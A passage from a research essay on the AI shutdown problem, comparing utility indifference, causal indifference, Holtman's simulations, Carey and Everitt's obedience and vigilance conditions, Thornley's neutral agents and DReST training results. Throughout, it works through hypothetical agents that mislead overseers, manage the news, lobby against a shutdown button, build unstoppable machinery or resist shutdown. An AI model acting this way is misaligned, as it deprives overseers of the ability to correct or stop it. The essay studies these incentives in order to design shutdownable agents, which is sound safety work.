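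Theorem 4 is about the first action. Let $v_N(a_1)$ and $v_S(a_1)$ be the values of the two branches before compensation. If the overseer doesn't press, the agent expects $v_N(a_1)$. If the overseer presses, it expects $v_S(a_1) + f(a_1)$, which is also $v_N(a_1)$. With $q$ as the chance that the overseer doesn't press,

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\, a_1] = q\,v_N(a_1) + (1-q)\,v_N(a_1) = v_N(a_1).$$

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent won't give up any normal utility, however little, to change it.

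In the running example, honesty is now worth 100 and misleading the overseer is worth 98. The agent loses 2 by misleading them, whether doing so shifts the odds by one percentage point or by fifty. The earlier condition for manipulation, $\delta\,(v_N^- - v_S) > q\chi$, becomes $\chi < 0$.

The compensation also works on an agent that would otherwise prefer shutdown. In an example where shutdown is worth 120, $U_N$ subtracts 60 for an act so alarming that the overseer would almost certainly press the button. The act is worth 118.4 to the agent without compensation but only 40 with it, because the agent then bears the whole penalty whether or not the overseer presses the button.

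Luck no longer matters either. If a lottery win raises $v_N$ from 100 to 150, the bonus also rises by 50. In a model with many steps, designers would need a separate bonus and penalty for every history the agent might have had so far.

Theorem 5 shows that, before a press, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises $U_N$ and believes nobody will ever press the button. Some simple learning programs behave a little like this. Arbital's article on utility indifference describes a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong about Q-learning, a common method in which a program values each situation by the best situation it could reach next. If people interrupt a Q-learner for a few rounds, it still values the situation as if it had made its best move, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. But Q-learners have no concept of being interrupted, and a more general agent probably would.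 Utility indifference is more ambitious because it is meant for an agent that fully understands the button.

### Managing the news

Armstrong recommended tying his original version to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed whatever else happens. An overseer's decision, however, depends on what the overseer has seen, which gives the agent a new way to raise its score.

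Soares and colleagues show this with a coin flip. $U_N$ gives the agent 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the flip, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, heads still has a 50% chance given that the button isn't pressed, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The expected value of $U_N$ given no press is then 10, and the compensation raises the shutdown branch to 10 as well.

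The arm has no effect on the coin, yet the agent would give up almost 5 to build it. Theorem 4 still holds, because the agent would build the arm to change which futures count towards $v_N$, not how often the button gets pressed.

The taxi driver could do something similar. Suppose airport trips earn $80 in light traffic and $40 in heavy traffic, and a passenger who changes destination pays the average of what uninterrupted trips earn. If the driver gets passengers to change destination whenever traffic is heavy, only the $80 trips go uninterrupted. The average is then $80, so the driver earns $80 every time.

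This could make terrible gambles attractive to an agent. Suppose it can choose between a task worth 100 for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 10 on average. But if the agent also arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, the compensated score is 1,000, so it takes the gamble. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every loss, so that people would press the button.

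The same reasoning gives the agent a reason to interfere with people who would press the button after something it likes. For example, suppose there is an even chance that the agent finds a shortcut. It values its task at 150 with the shortcut and 50 without, but the overseer thinks the shortcut is dangerous. The agent's score depends on when the overseer would press:

| Chance of a press after a shortcut | Chance of a press otherwise | Overall chance of a press | Agent's score |
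|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 70 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 100 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 130 |

The agent doesn't care whether the overseer presses the button 20% or 80% of the time, as long as taking the shortcut doesn't change that probability. But if the overseer is worried about shortcuts, the agent would give up as much as 30 units of utility to persuade them to disregard shortcuts when deciding whether to press, and as much as 60 to reverse their judgement. The agent gives its lowest score to the overseer who uses the button as its designers intended, to catch cases where $U_N$ is wrong about what is good.

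Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent that reasons about what its actions cause might avoid the problem.

### Manipulation that pays for itself

Even if designers solved that problem, the agent would still manipulate people when $\chi$ is negative, meaning that manipulation helps with the agent's ordinary task. Carey and Everitt construct an example of this.

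In the example, the overseer is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. If the agent is honest, the overseer asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. If the agent manipulates the overseer, an overseer who wants a shutdown fails to ask for it half the time. When the overseer doesn't ask, the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying on, plus a bonus $\gamma$ if it manipulated the overseer. When the overseer does ask, the agent loses reward if it stays on and gets 0 if it shuts down.

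With compensation, honesty is worth 1 and manipulation is worth $1 + \gamma$. The agent therefore manipulates the overseer for any positive $\gamma$. It obeys every request it receives, but in a quarter of all cases the overseer wanted a shutdown and didn't ask for one. The overseer loses 4 in each of these cases.

The agent manipulates the overseer to get the bonus. It gains nothing from the overseer's failure to request shutdown, which is a side effect. A customer service agent trained on satisfaction ratings could easily be in this position, since flattering people may raise the ratings they give and also make them less likely to notice problems.

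Utility indifference still helps in such cases. In the running example, suppose a misleading report saves the agent from answering questions and raises $v_N$ from 100 to 102. Without compensation, shutdown is worth 0, so misleading the overseer is worth 0.8 × 102 = 81.6 and honesty is worth 50, a difference of 31.6. With compensation, the difference is only 2. A trained aversion to misleading people would then have to outweigh only that side benefit, and wouldn't have to be stronger when the value gap is larger.

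But the compensated function gives the agent no reason to keep the overseer informed. If explaining a flaw in its plan would lower normal utility by 0.1, the agent won't explain it.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference is enough under certain conditions. The most important is that the overseer remains able and willing to ask for a shutdown when one is needed, whatever the agent first does to maximise $U_N$ on the assumption that nobody will ask. The agent must also remain able to obey after any such first action, shutting down must do no harm, and both possible instructions must always have some chance of being given. The condition about the overseer assumes away most of the manipulation problem, because it requires a $U_N$ that never rewards actions that impair the overseer's judgement.

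### Successors that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement was that any helpers the agent builds also obey shutdown commands. The compensation term removes the agent's incentive to make sure they do.

In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machinery stop safely on command takes a little extra time, which lowers $v_N$ from 100 to 99. Suppose also $U_S$ gives 0 for a shutdown in which the machinery stops and −1,000 for one in which it keeps running.

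| Machinery | $v_N$ | $v_S$ | Compensation ($f$) | Value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Never stops | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds the unstoppable machinery because the compensation it receives for a shutdown fully offsets the harm, however bad the shutdown would be. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent will accept any loss under $U_S$, however large, for any gain under $U_N$, however small. Arbital credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, and draws the moral "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

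The agent would keep its own shutdown routine without compensation, but with compensation it would delete the routine to free a little memory. Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might keep its indifference and still undermine the purpose of that indifference, for instance by raising the value of defecting in situations the indifference didn't cover.

Soares and colleagues think this failure will be harder to fix than the coin problem. They trace it to their fifth requirement, that the agent should otherwise maximise $U_N$. An agent that cared only about $U_N$ would also take the extra point, so designers who want obedient machinery have to accept some loss of normal utility and decide how much. An agent told to preserve the shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

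### Giving each branch a fixed weight

Another way to make the agent care about $U_S$ is to give both branches fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press. Arbital's example uses 0.75 and 0.25:

$$0.75\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] + 0.25\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

This solves the machinery problem, because machinery that stops on command scores 0.75 × 99 = 74.25 and unstoppable machinery scores 75 − 250 = −175. In the running example, with shutdown worth 0, honesty scores 75 and misleading the overseer scores 73.5, so the agent still has no reason to give up value to change the odds.

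But the agent can still manage the news. In Arbital's counterexample, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Suppose $U_N$ gives 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while $U_S$ gives 0 in either case. If the agent does nothing, its score is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If it takes control of the shutdown button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, then the asteroid always misses when the button isn't pressed, and the score is 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%, though the asteroid is as likely to hit as before. It could raise its score on a lottery ticket in the same way, by committing to press the button if the ticket loses.

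The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the weights to match the real chance of a press under the action the agent chooses. Under a simple version of this rule, there may be no action that meets the requirement. Suppose both utility functions count an impact as bad, and the agent begins by assuming a 10% chance of a press. Pressing exactly when the asteroid hits then seems to make an impact only 10% likely. But under that plan the real chance of a press is 99%. Once the agent assumes 99%, it does better with the reverse plan, pressing exactly when the asteroid misses, which seems to make an impact only 1% likely. The real chance of a press is then 1%, which makes the original plan look better again, so the agent never settles on a plan.

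### Causal indifference

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal changed how the agent imagines a press. In causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt attribute to a 2016 post by Taylor, the agent imagines that someone reaches in from outside and sets the overseer's request, leaving everything that happened beforehand as it was. Researchers write such an intervention as $\text{do}(\cdot)$. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

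$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{do}(\text{no request})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{do}(\text{request})].$$

This removes the incentive to manage the news, because setting the button to "not pressed" by hand leaves the coin equally likely to land heads or tails, with or without the mechanical arm. The arm adds nothing to the 5 the agent expects, so the agent won't spend resources on it. The agent also won't spend resources to change when the overseer would press the button, because it ignores the overseer's real reasons for pressing.

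The agent also prepares for shutdown, because machinery that stops on command scores 99 + 0 = 99, while unstoppable machinery scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. This works only if the penalty under $U_S$ is large enough. If unstoppable machinery lowered $U_S$ by only half a point, the agent would build it to gain one point under $U_N$. Carey and Everitt prove that, with a large enough penalty, the agent obeys as long as it has some way to obey at the start.

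Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent would misjudge the real world, because it ignores what a press normally indicates. Suppose the power fails on 1% of days, but 90% of shutdown requests come during power failures. Most real shutdowns would then need a backup battery to be safe. But an agent that imagines someone setting the request by hand still puts the chance of a power failure at only 1%, so it may decide the battery isn't worth buying.

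Causal indifference doesn't stop the manipulation in Carey and Everitt's example. It removes one reason to manipulate, since the agent ignores the effect of manipulation on the shutdown request, but the agent has another. When it imagines that nobody requests a shutdown, manipulation adds $\gamma$ to its reward, and when it imagines a request, it gets 0 either way. It therefore manipulates the overseer, as it does under utility indifference.

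### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested a version of utility indifference on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and knows exactly how its world works. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars and press a button after six steps. From then on, each new petrol car is worth −2. The agent can give up one petrol car in any step to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

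Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press even when each attempt delayed the press by only a tenth of a step. With a delay of half a step per attempt, it began lobbying immediately. With a delay of two steps, it eventually lobbied every other step, which put off the press indefinitely.

Holtman also varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was below 2 and for an earlier press when it was above 2. At exactly 2, production was worth the same before and after the press, and the agent didn't lobby. The theory predicts this pattern because the value gap changes sign at 2.

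Designers can't usually find the right number in advance, so Holtman had the agent calculate its own compensation at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world when people press the button, and $V_N$ and $V_S$ are the values of continuing from $x$ under the normal and shutdown rewards. With this compensation, the agent didn't lobby in any of the simulations Holtman compared, even when a single attempt could move the button press by five steps.

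Basing the compensation on the state when the button is pressed also removes the incentive to manage the news. In the coin example, a press after tails would give the agent only the value of tails, which is 0, so building the arm would leave the average at 5.

Some of the agent's behaviour was still strange, because it planned as if nobody would ever press the button. Although it knew when the press was coming, it interrupted production one step beforehand to install petrol car equipment that it never used. It also would not give up even one car to save the electric production line it would need after the press.

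Holtman got the agent to protect the production line by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the shutdown rewards couldn't achieve some minimum value. The agent also chose a stoppable controller for a second petrol car factory, whereas before it had been indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable one. But the shutdown rewards counted only finished cars, so the penalty wouldn't discourage an unstoppable factory that made only engines. For such cases, Holtman relies partly on the agent usually wanting helpers it can redirect, since its plans may change.

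Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation. What happened after the press then affected the agent's choices enough for it to pick the stoppable controller, but it also started lobbying weakly again. This suggests that designers may be able to get better preparation by accepting a little manipulation.

The agent might also change its own reward function. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars to delete the compensation term. It refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for changing its rewards, the agent held out for about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty could make the agent spend heavily on defences against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. Such a penalty would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because even an implausible threat to change its rewards would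 be worth giving in to.

Compensation cannot remove an incentive that is already part of $U_N$. Holtman gave the agent one action that pressed the button and another that disabled it. When these actions reduced production by 1% in that step, the agent took neither. When they increased production by 1%, it was willing to take either. Carey and Everitt's example has the same structure, but the agent gets a bonus for manipulation instead of extra production.

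Holtman thinks that designers can usually prevent this by making the button hard to tamper with. For instance, the agent could need regular permission messages, signed with a secret key, to keep using its normal rewards. People would press the button by stopping the messages, and the agent would have to steal the key to prevent that. This seems to protect the button well, but an overseer's opinions are harder to protect than a key. Lobbying in the simulation always used up a car, so the results provide no evidence that compensation works when manipulation uses no resources or brings the agent a net gain.

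Holtman says that the final design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, while Carey and Everitt say that no existing algorithm meets all their criteria. The two claims can be reconciled. Holtman's proofs cover only worlds that satisfy certain constraints, and the design relies on an expected preference for controllable helpers to meet the fourth requirement. Carey and Everitt use the broader informal definition of corrigibility, under which the agent must not try to manipulate people at all and should tell them when a safety measure breaks. Holtman also mentions a later paper describing an agent that meets every formal requirement but is still less corrigible than people would want.

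### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define the behaviour they want rather than adjusting the agent's incentives and hoping it behaves well. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it satisfies three constraints that they would place on reward maximisation: obedience to shutdown requests, both by the agent and by any helpers it has built; vigilance by the overseer; and caution, meaning that shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

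An agent that meets all three conditions leaves the overseer, on average, at least as well off as a neutral outcome with a value of 0 would. Whenever the overseer's information suggests that continuing would be worse than shutdown, vigilance means that they ask for a shutdown and obedience means that they get it. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, given what they know. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as if it always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

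Without caution, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's records and destroys the old system, so that shutting it down would do the hospital 50 units of harm. If the agent's continued mistakes would do only 20, a vigilant overseer would let it keep running, and the agent would obey any request it received. The hospital would still be 20 units worse off than if it had never used the agent.

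Vigilance is the condition that indifference doesn't guarantee. In Carey and Everitt's example, the manipulated overseer sometimes wants a shutdown and doesn't ask for it. This violates vigilance even though the agent had no interest in suppressing the request, because vigilance depends on the overseer's actual decisions, not on the agent's reason for manipulating them.

The definition still allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure helps people more than the manipulation harms them, a vigilant overseer has no reason to ask for a shutdown. An agent could also manipulate people into being vigilant.

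Carey and Everitt also show why they don't settle for anything weaker than obedience and vigilance. They prove that the two together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. Roughly, an agent is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even if their values and behaviour changed, provided they didn't become less vigilant. If the overseer ever fails to make a necessary request, or the agent would ever disobey, we can imagine values on which that failure is so harmful that shutting the agent down would have been better.

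Designers can calculate the compensation used in utility indifference from $U_N$, $U_S$ and the agent's predictions, without knowing what the overseer values. Vigilance and caution depend on the overseer's real values, which $U_N$ may misrepresent. Only obedience does not depend on those values, though it still requires a good definition of shutdown.

Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate these conditions with partial knowledge. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, agents could learn to explain the consequences of their plans, and researchers could use tools that examine an agent's internal workings to detect lies. To support caution, designers could reward agents for keeping their effects small or reversible. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with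 probability one. A method that kept the overseer vigilant 99% of the time might still be safe enough in practice, depending on how much harm the agent did in the remaining 1%. To judge that harm, designers would again need to know what the overseer values.

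## Can an agent be built that does not compare the two branches?

Utility indifference gives the two branches equal value, but the agent still compares them. Another approach is to build an agent that has no preference between them and doesn't acquire one when either branch gets better or worse. Thornley arrived at this idea through two theorems about when agents manipulate a shutdown button.

### From a preference to a press

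In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change the chance of a press and nothing else, as in the running example with the cost of manipulation set to zero. The theorem has six conditions, which in plain words are these:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
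- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it also prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.
- Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

Suppose the agent prefers the future in which nobody presses. Since it doesn't mind tampering, the three actions matter to it only in how likely they make a press. Preventing a press makes the future it prefers most likely, so it always does that. If it prefers the future with a press, it always causes one. Even a slight preference is enough, because the agent loses nothing by manipulating people.

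The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, it is exactly indifferent between them. The patience theorem also requires completeness. If the agent is exactly indifferent between A and B, any improvement to A, however small, makes it prefer A.

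In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. With six possible scores for each length, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. With a hundred possible scores instead of six, it could be indifferent in at most 1% of the pairs. Useful work requires fine distinctions, and an agent that makes them will nearly always care whether someone presses the button.

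### Which condition to give up

To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, designers have to make it violate at least one of these conditions, but most are poor candidates. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be of little use, and so would one that didn't want a better chance of a better outcome. Thornley thinks designers might be able to train an agent with intransitive preferences, but he can't see how that would stop it from manipulating people. An agent that dislikes tampering violates the last of the six conditions, but its dislike may be too weak or too narrow. Utility indifference violates the first, but it has the side effects already described.

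*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up the remaining condition, completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. Assigning each flavour a single number cannot represent these preferences. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

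He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything an agent does and everything that happens to it until it shuts down, and its length is the number of steps it lasts. An agent that makes paperclips would prefer five paperclips to four if both trajectories lasted two steps. It would have no preference between one paperclip in a short trajectory and a million in a longer one. Improving either trajectory would not create a preference.

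A standard objection is that people can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than it started. A capable agent might notice this danger and fill in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices constrain present ones, but designers only need the agent to be able to stick to its plan.

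### From random choice to neutrality

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that a deployed agent will never face quite that choice. A competent agent doesn't treat any shutdown time as impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. It therefore expects every action to leave some chance of both early and late shutdown. Its actions differ only in how likely they make each shutdown time and in what it achieves if shut down at that time.

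He then assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, a customer who lets a wheel pick their ice cream because they have no favourite flavour won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From this he derives neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. If one action is at least as good as another at every length, and better at some length, the agent takes it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

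To apply this to the running example, we suppose the overseer either presses the button after a week or lets the agent finish. The agent can send an honest report or give up 2 units of work to write a misleading one.

| | Value if shut down after a week | Value if it finishes | Chance of finishing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Misleading report | 8 | 98 | 80% | 80 |

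An agent that maximises expected utility misleads the overseer, but a neutral agent is honest because honesty is better by 2 at both lengths. It would still be honest even if finishing were worth a million. For the same reason, it would not give anything up to alarm people into pressing the button. In terms of the earlier inequality, the agent acts as if its influence $\delta$ were zero, but designers don't have to give it that false belief.

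Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one action is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose an agent can earn \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 at the next step if it is still running. For such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition from further assumptions about rational choice. The agent maximises

$$\sum_l w_l\,\mathbb{E}[u_l \mid \text{length } l;\, a],$$

where $u_l$ is the utility of what happens in a trajectory of length $l$ and $w_l$ is a fixed weight. Designers set the weights by training the agent to treat certain gambles as equal. With equal weights, taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die. Such a person would still save money, but wouldn't pay for medicine that only prolonged life.

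The formula resembles Arbital's proposal to give each branch a fixed weight, but it scores an early shutdown by the work done before it instead of by a separate $U_S$.

### Manipulation that still pays

A neutral agent has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown, but it may manipulate people for other reasons. In Thornley's closest example, an agent can earn its user \$1 legally or steal \$2. The chance that people shut it down at the next step, before it can earn another \$100, is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works legally. Legal work would earn about \$100 on average and theft about \$3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft brings in more whether it is shut down at the next step (\$2 rather than \$1) or not (\$102 rather than \$101).

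The same applies to an agent that can raise its ratings by flattering customers or get a larger budget by lying about its progress. Neutrality also removes a deterrent, since the agent won't behave better to avoid being shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike theft, and repeat this until it behaves well. This is a good answer for misconduct that people notice, but a weaker one for deception, which may leave them unaware that anything needs correcting.

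Overseers can also correct an agent without shutting it down, for example by cutting its budget or its access to a database. Thornley counts only a specific shutdown signal as the end of a trajectory, so that a neutral robot will still look out for cars. In his example, a robot that crosses a road immediately has a 50% chance of being disabled and expects 2 units of utility before its scheduled shutdown, while one that waits for a gap gets 3, so the robot waits. A budget cut would likewise leave an agent less able to do its work without changing the length of its trajectory. Suppose a cut would reduce an agent's utility from 100 units to 40, and misleading the overseer would lower the chance of a cut from 50% to 20% but use up 2 units. The agent would then expect 70 units if it were honest and 86 if it misled the overseer, so a neutral agent would mislead them.

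Some interference would be accidental. Thornley imagines an agent that happens to build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button, and recommends having several buttons. Now suppose the agent leaves a flaw out of its report because explaining it would take time. Several buttons don't help in this case, because the same misinformed person decides whether to press any of them. If the omission neither saves nor loses anything, neutrality doesn't apply, and the agent may choose at random whether to mention the flaw.

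There is another exception when the agent learns something from its own survival. Suppose that allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip at the short length and 3 at the long one, while resisting yields 0 and 10, because an agent that had resisted and survived would conclude that it was powerful. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance, and with equal weights the agent prefers it by 10 to 4. Thornley expects such an agent to resist with as little effort as possible, because surviving that way would be even better evidence of power. This reply is less reassuring about manipulation, because a low-effort attempt to mislead someone might succeed, whereas a low-effort attempt to block an off-switch would probably fail.

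Neutral agents also manage the news, as agents with utility indifference do. In the earlier example, the overseer was more likely to press the button if the agent found a shortcut, and reversing that tendency raised the agent's expected value in the futures without a press from 70 to 130. If an early shutdown comes before the shortcut matters, a neutral agent with equal weights would accept a loss of almost 30 at each length to reverse the tendency. Thornley replies that the agent needs resources to arrange such things in advance, and that the way that takes the fewest resources will probably be easy to see. In his example, building a robot that resists shutdown after good news raises the agent's score from 4.5 to about 5.3, but if the robot costs \$1, the score falls to about 3.3. Talking to the overseer in advance could have the same effect as the robot and take far fewer resources.

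### Training simple agents to choose at random

Training in a fully observable environment never requires randomness, because some optimal strategy always makes the same choice in the same situation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a different reward. The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to tell the rounds apart, and each length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

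$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This reward is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

Suppose there are two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$. If an agent has chosen the short length ten times in a row, its next reward is multiplied by 0.59 if it chooses short again and by 1.69 if it chooses long. It can't alternate, because it doesn't remember earlier rounds. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability, then collect as much as possible at the chosen length.

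They tested this in gridworlds, which are small maps that an agent crosses one square at a time. In the main one, the game ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured how evenly an agent chose between game lengths using entropy, $-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two equally often. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and had an average entropy of 0.20, while the DReST agents averaged 0.99. The ordinary agents collected 94% of the most they could have at their chosen length, and the DReST agents collected 90%.

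Designers of real agents often won't know $m$. When the researchers left it out, entropy stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin at one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin at the other. An entropy of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time. The researchers argue that even this is enough for neutrality, since an agent that is willing to choose at random with uneven odds has no reason to give anything up to shift the odds further. This argument is about competent agents, and these experiments didn't test it.

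### Larger networks and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many gridworlds with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new ones. On the new grids, the DReST agents had entropies of 0.75 and 0.77, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected more of what was available at their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, and the researchers suspect that random choice made the DReST agents less likely to memorise particular grids.

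They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result for both a default run and a longer one. After training, both models split their probability almost equally between the two better results, including on types of tasks they hadn't seen.

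The main test used 500 prompts in which the model could give up some of its score to change the odds of shutdown, a choice that had never come up in training. In one prompt, a speech would score 4 if the model was shut down early and 9 if it was shut down late, with a 60% chance of an early shutdown. The model could spend time lowering that chance to 30%, but the speech would then score 3 or 8. This would raise the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral model should decline because the score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late.

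| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing was the likelier choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The first row matters more for models that choose by sampling, as language models usually do, although the second row looks like a near-complete success. A neutral model would have zero probability of giving something up to influence its shutdown, whereas Qwen would still have done so about three times in ten.

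The training did more than make the models choose at random, which would have moved both towards 0.5. In a control where influencing shutdown did not lower the score, Qwen was close to evenly split. Where influencing shutdown improved the score at each length, Qwen favoured it, as a neutral agent should. Llama remained reluctant even when it improved the score. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown whatever the consequences, which would be safe but would not be neutrality.

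An earlier version of the experiment came closest to testing manipulation. Its prompts told a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, that it could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. Training reduced how often the model chose to influence the overseer from 91% to 47%, but we would expect about the same rate from a model that had merely learned to choose at random. In both versions the model picked from options that set out the consequences, so neither shows whether a neutral agent would avoid misleading people during a long task in which it had to think of the deception itself.

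### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The person reasons that they will be better off having kept the money whether or not they go to jail, but this ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that pressing a delay button would give it time to collect more coins. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both of the game's coins, while a neutral agent does this only some of the time. We can make the neutral agent's loss as large as we like by adding coins that can be collected only in the longer game.

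An agent that chooses each of two run lengths half the time loses at most half the value of the longer run. The loss can be greater in deployment, where a neutral agent never gives up anything to make a longer run more likely. It would refuse to give up one coin now, for example, even if doing so raised the chance of a run worth 1,000 coins from 10% to 90%.

Thornley discussed a similar pattern of reasoning before Thorstad's paper appeared. He points out that it fails for people because they prefer one combination to the other, as the taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but the agent's users still lose the coins.

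Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness only against what it could have achieved in a run of the same length, and they accept that this differs from the ordinary measure. They chose it because rewarding total coins would train the agent to prefer longer runs, the preference they are trying to remove. They leave ordinary usefulness to future experiments. Thornley expects neutral agents to be useful as long as an early shutdown is unlikely, because they invest for the future and protect themselves from accidents.

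I think the loss is smaller than Thorstad's example suggests, because people can decide to keep a productive agent running. They lose the agent's own initiative. It won't spend a minute asking for an extra hour to finish a report, so somebody else has to notice that the hour is worth granting. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting serious resistance is incomplete.

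### Learners that ignore interruptions

Designers could also choose a learning method that never teaches the agent to avoid interruptions. Q-learning is one such method, as Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016, and a modified version of SARSA, a related method, is another.

For example, suppose a task is worth 100, people interrupt the agent half the time, and a detour worth 98 prevents interruptions. An agent that learns from its average results values the direct route at 50 and takes the detour. A Q-learner values the direct route at 100 because that is the best it could have done from there, so it takes the direct route despite the interruptions.

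Thornley and colleagues report a later test by Jan Leike and others that fits this account. In a gridworld, Rainbow, an algorithm based on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. Safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it receives. A2C is one of these, as are the methods in the DReST experiments. Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility only guarantees that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent may still generalise badly and resist shutdown in deployment.

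### Putting deference first

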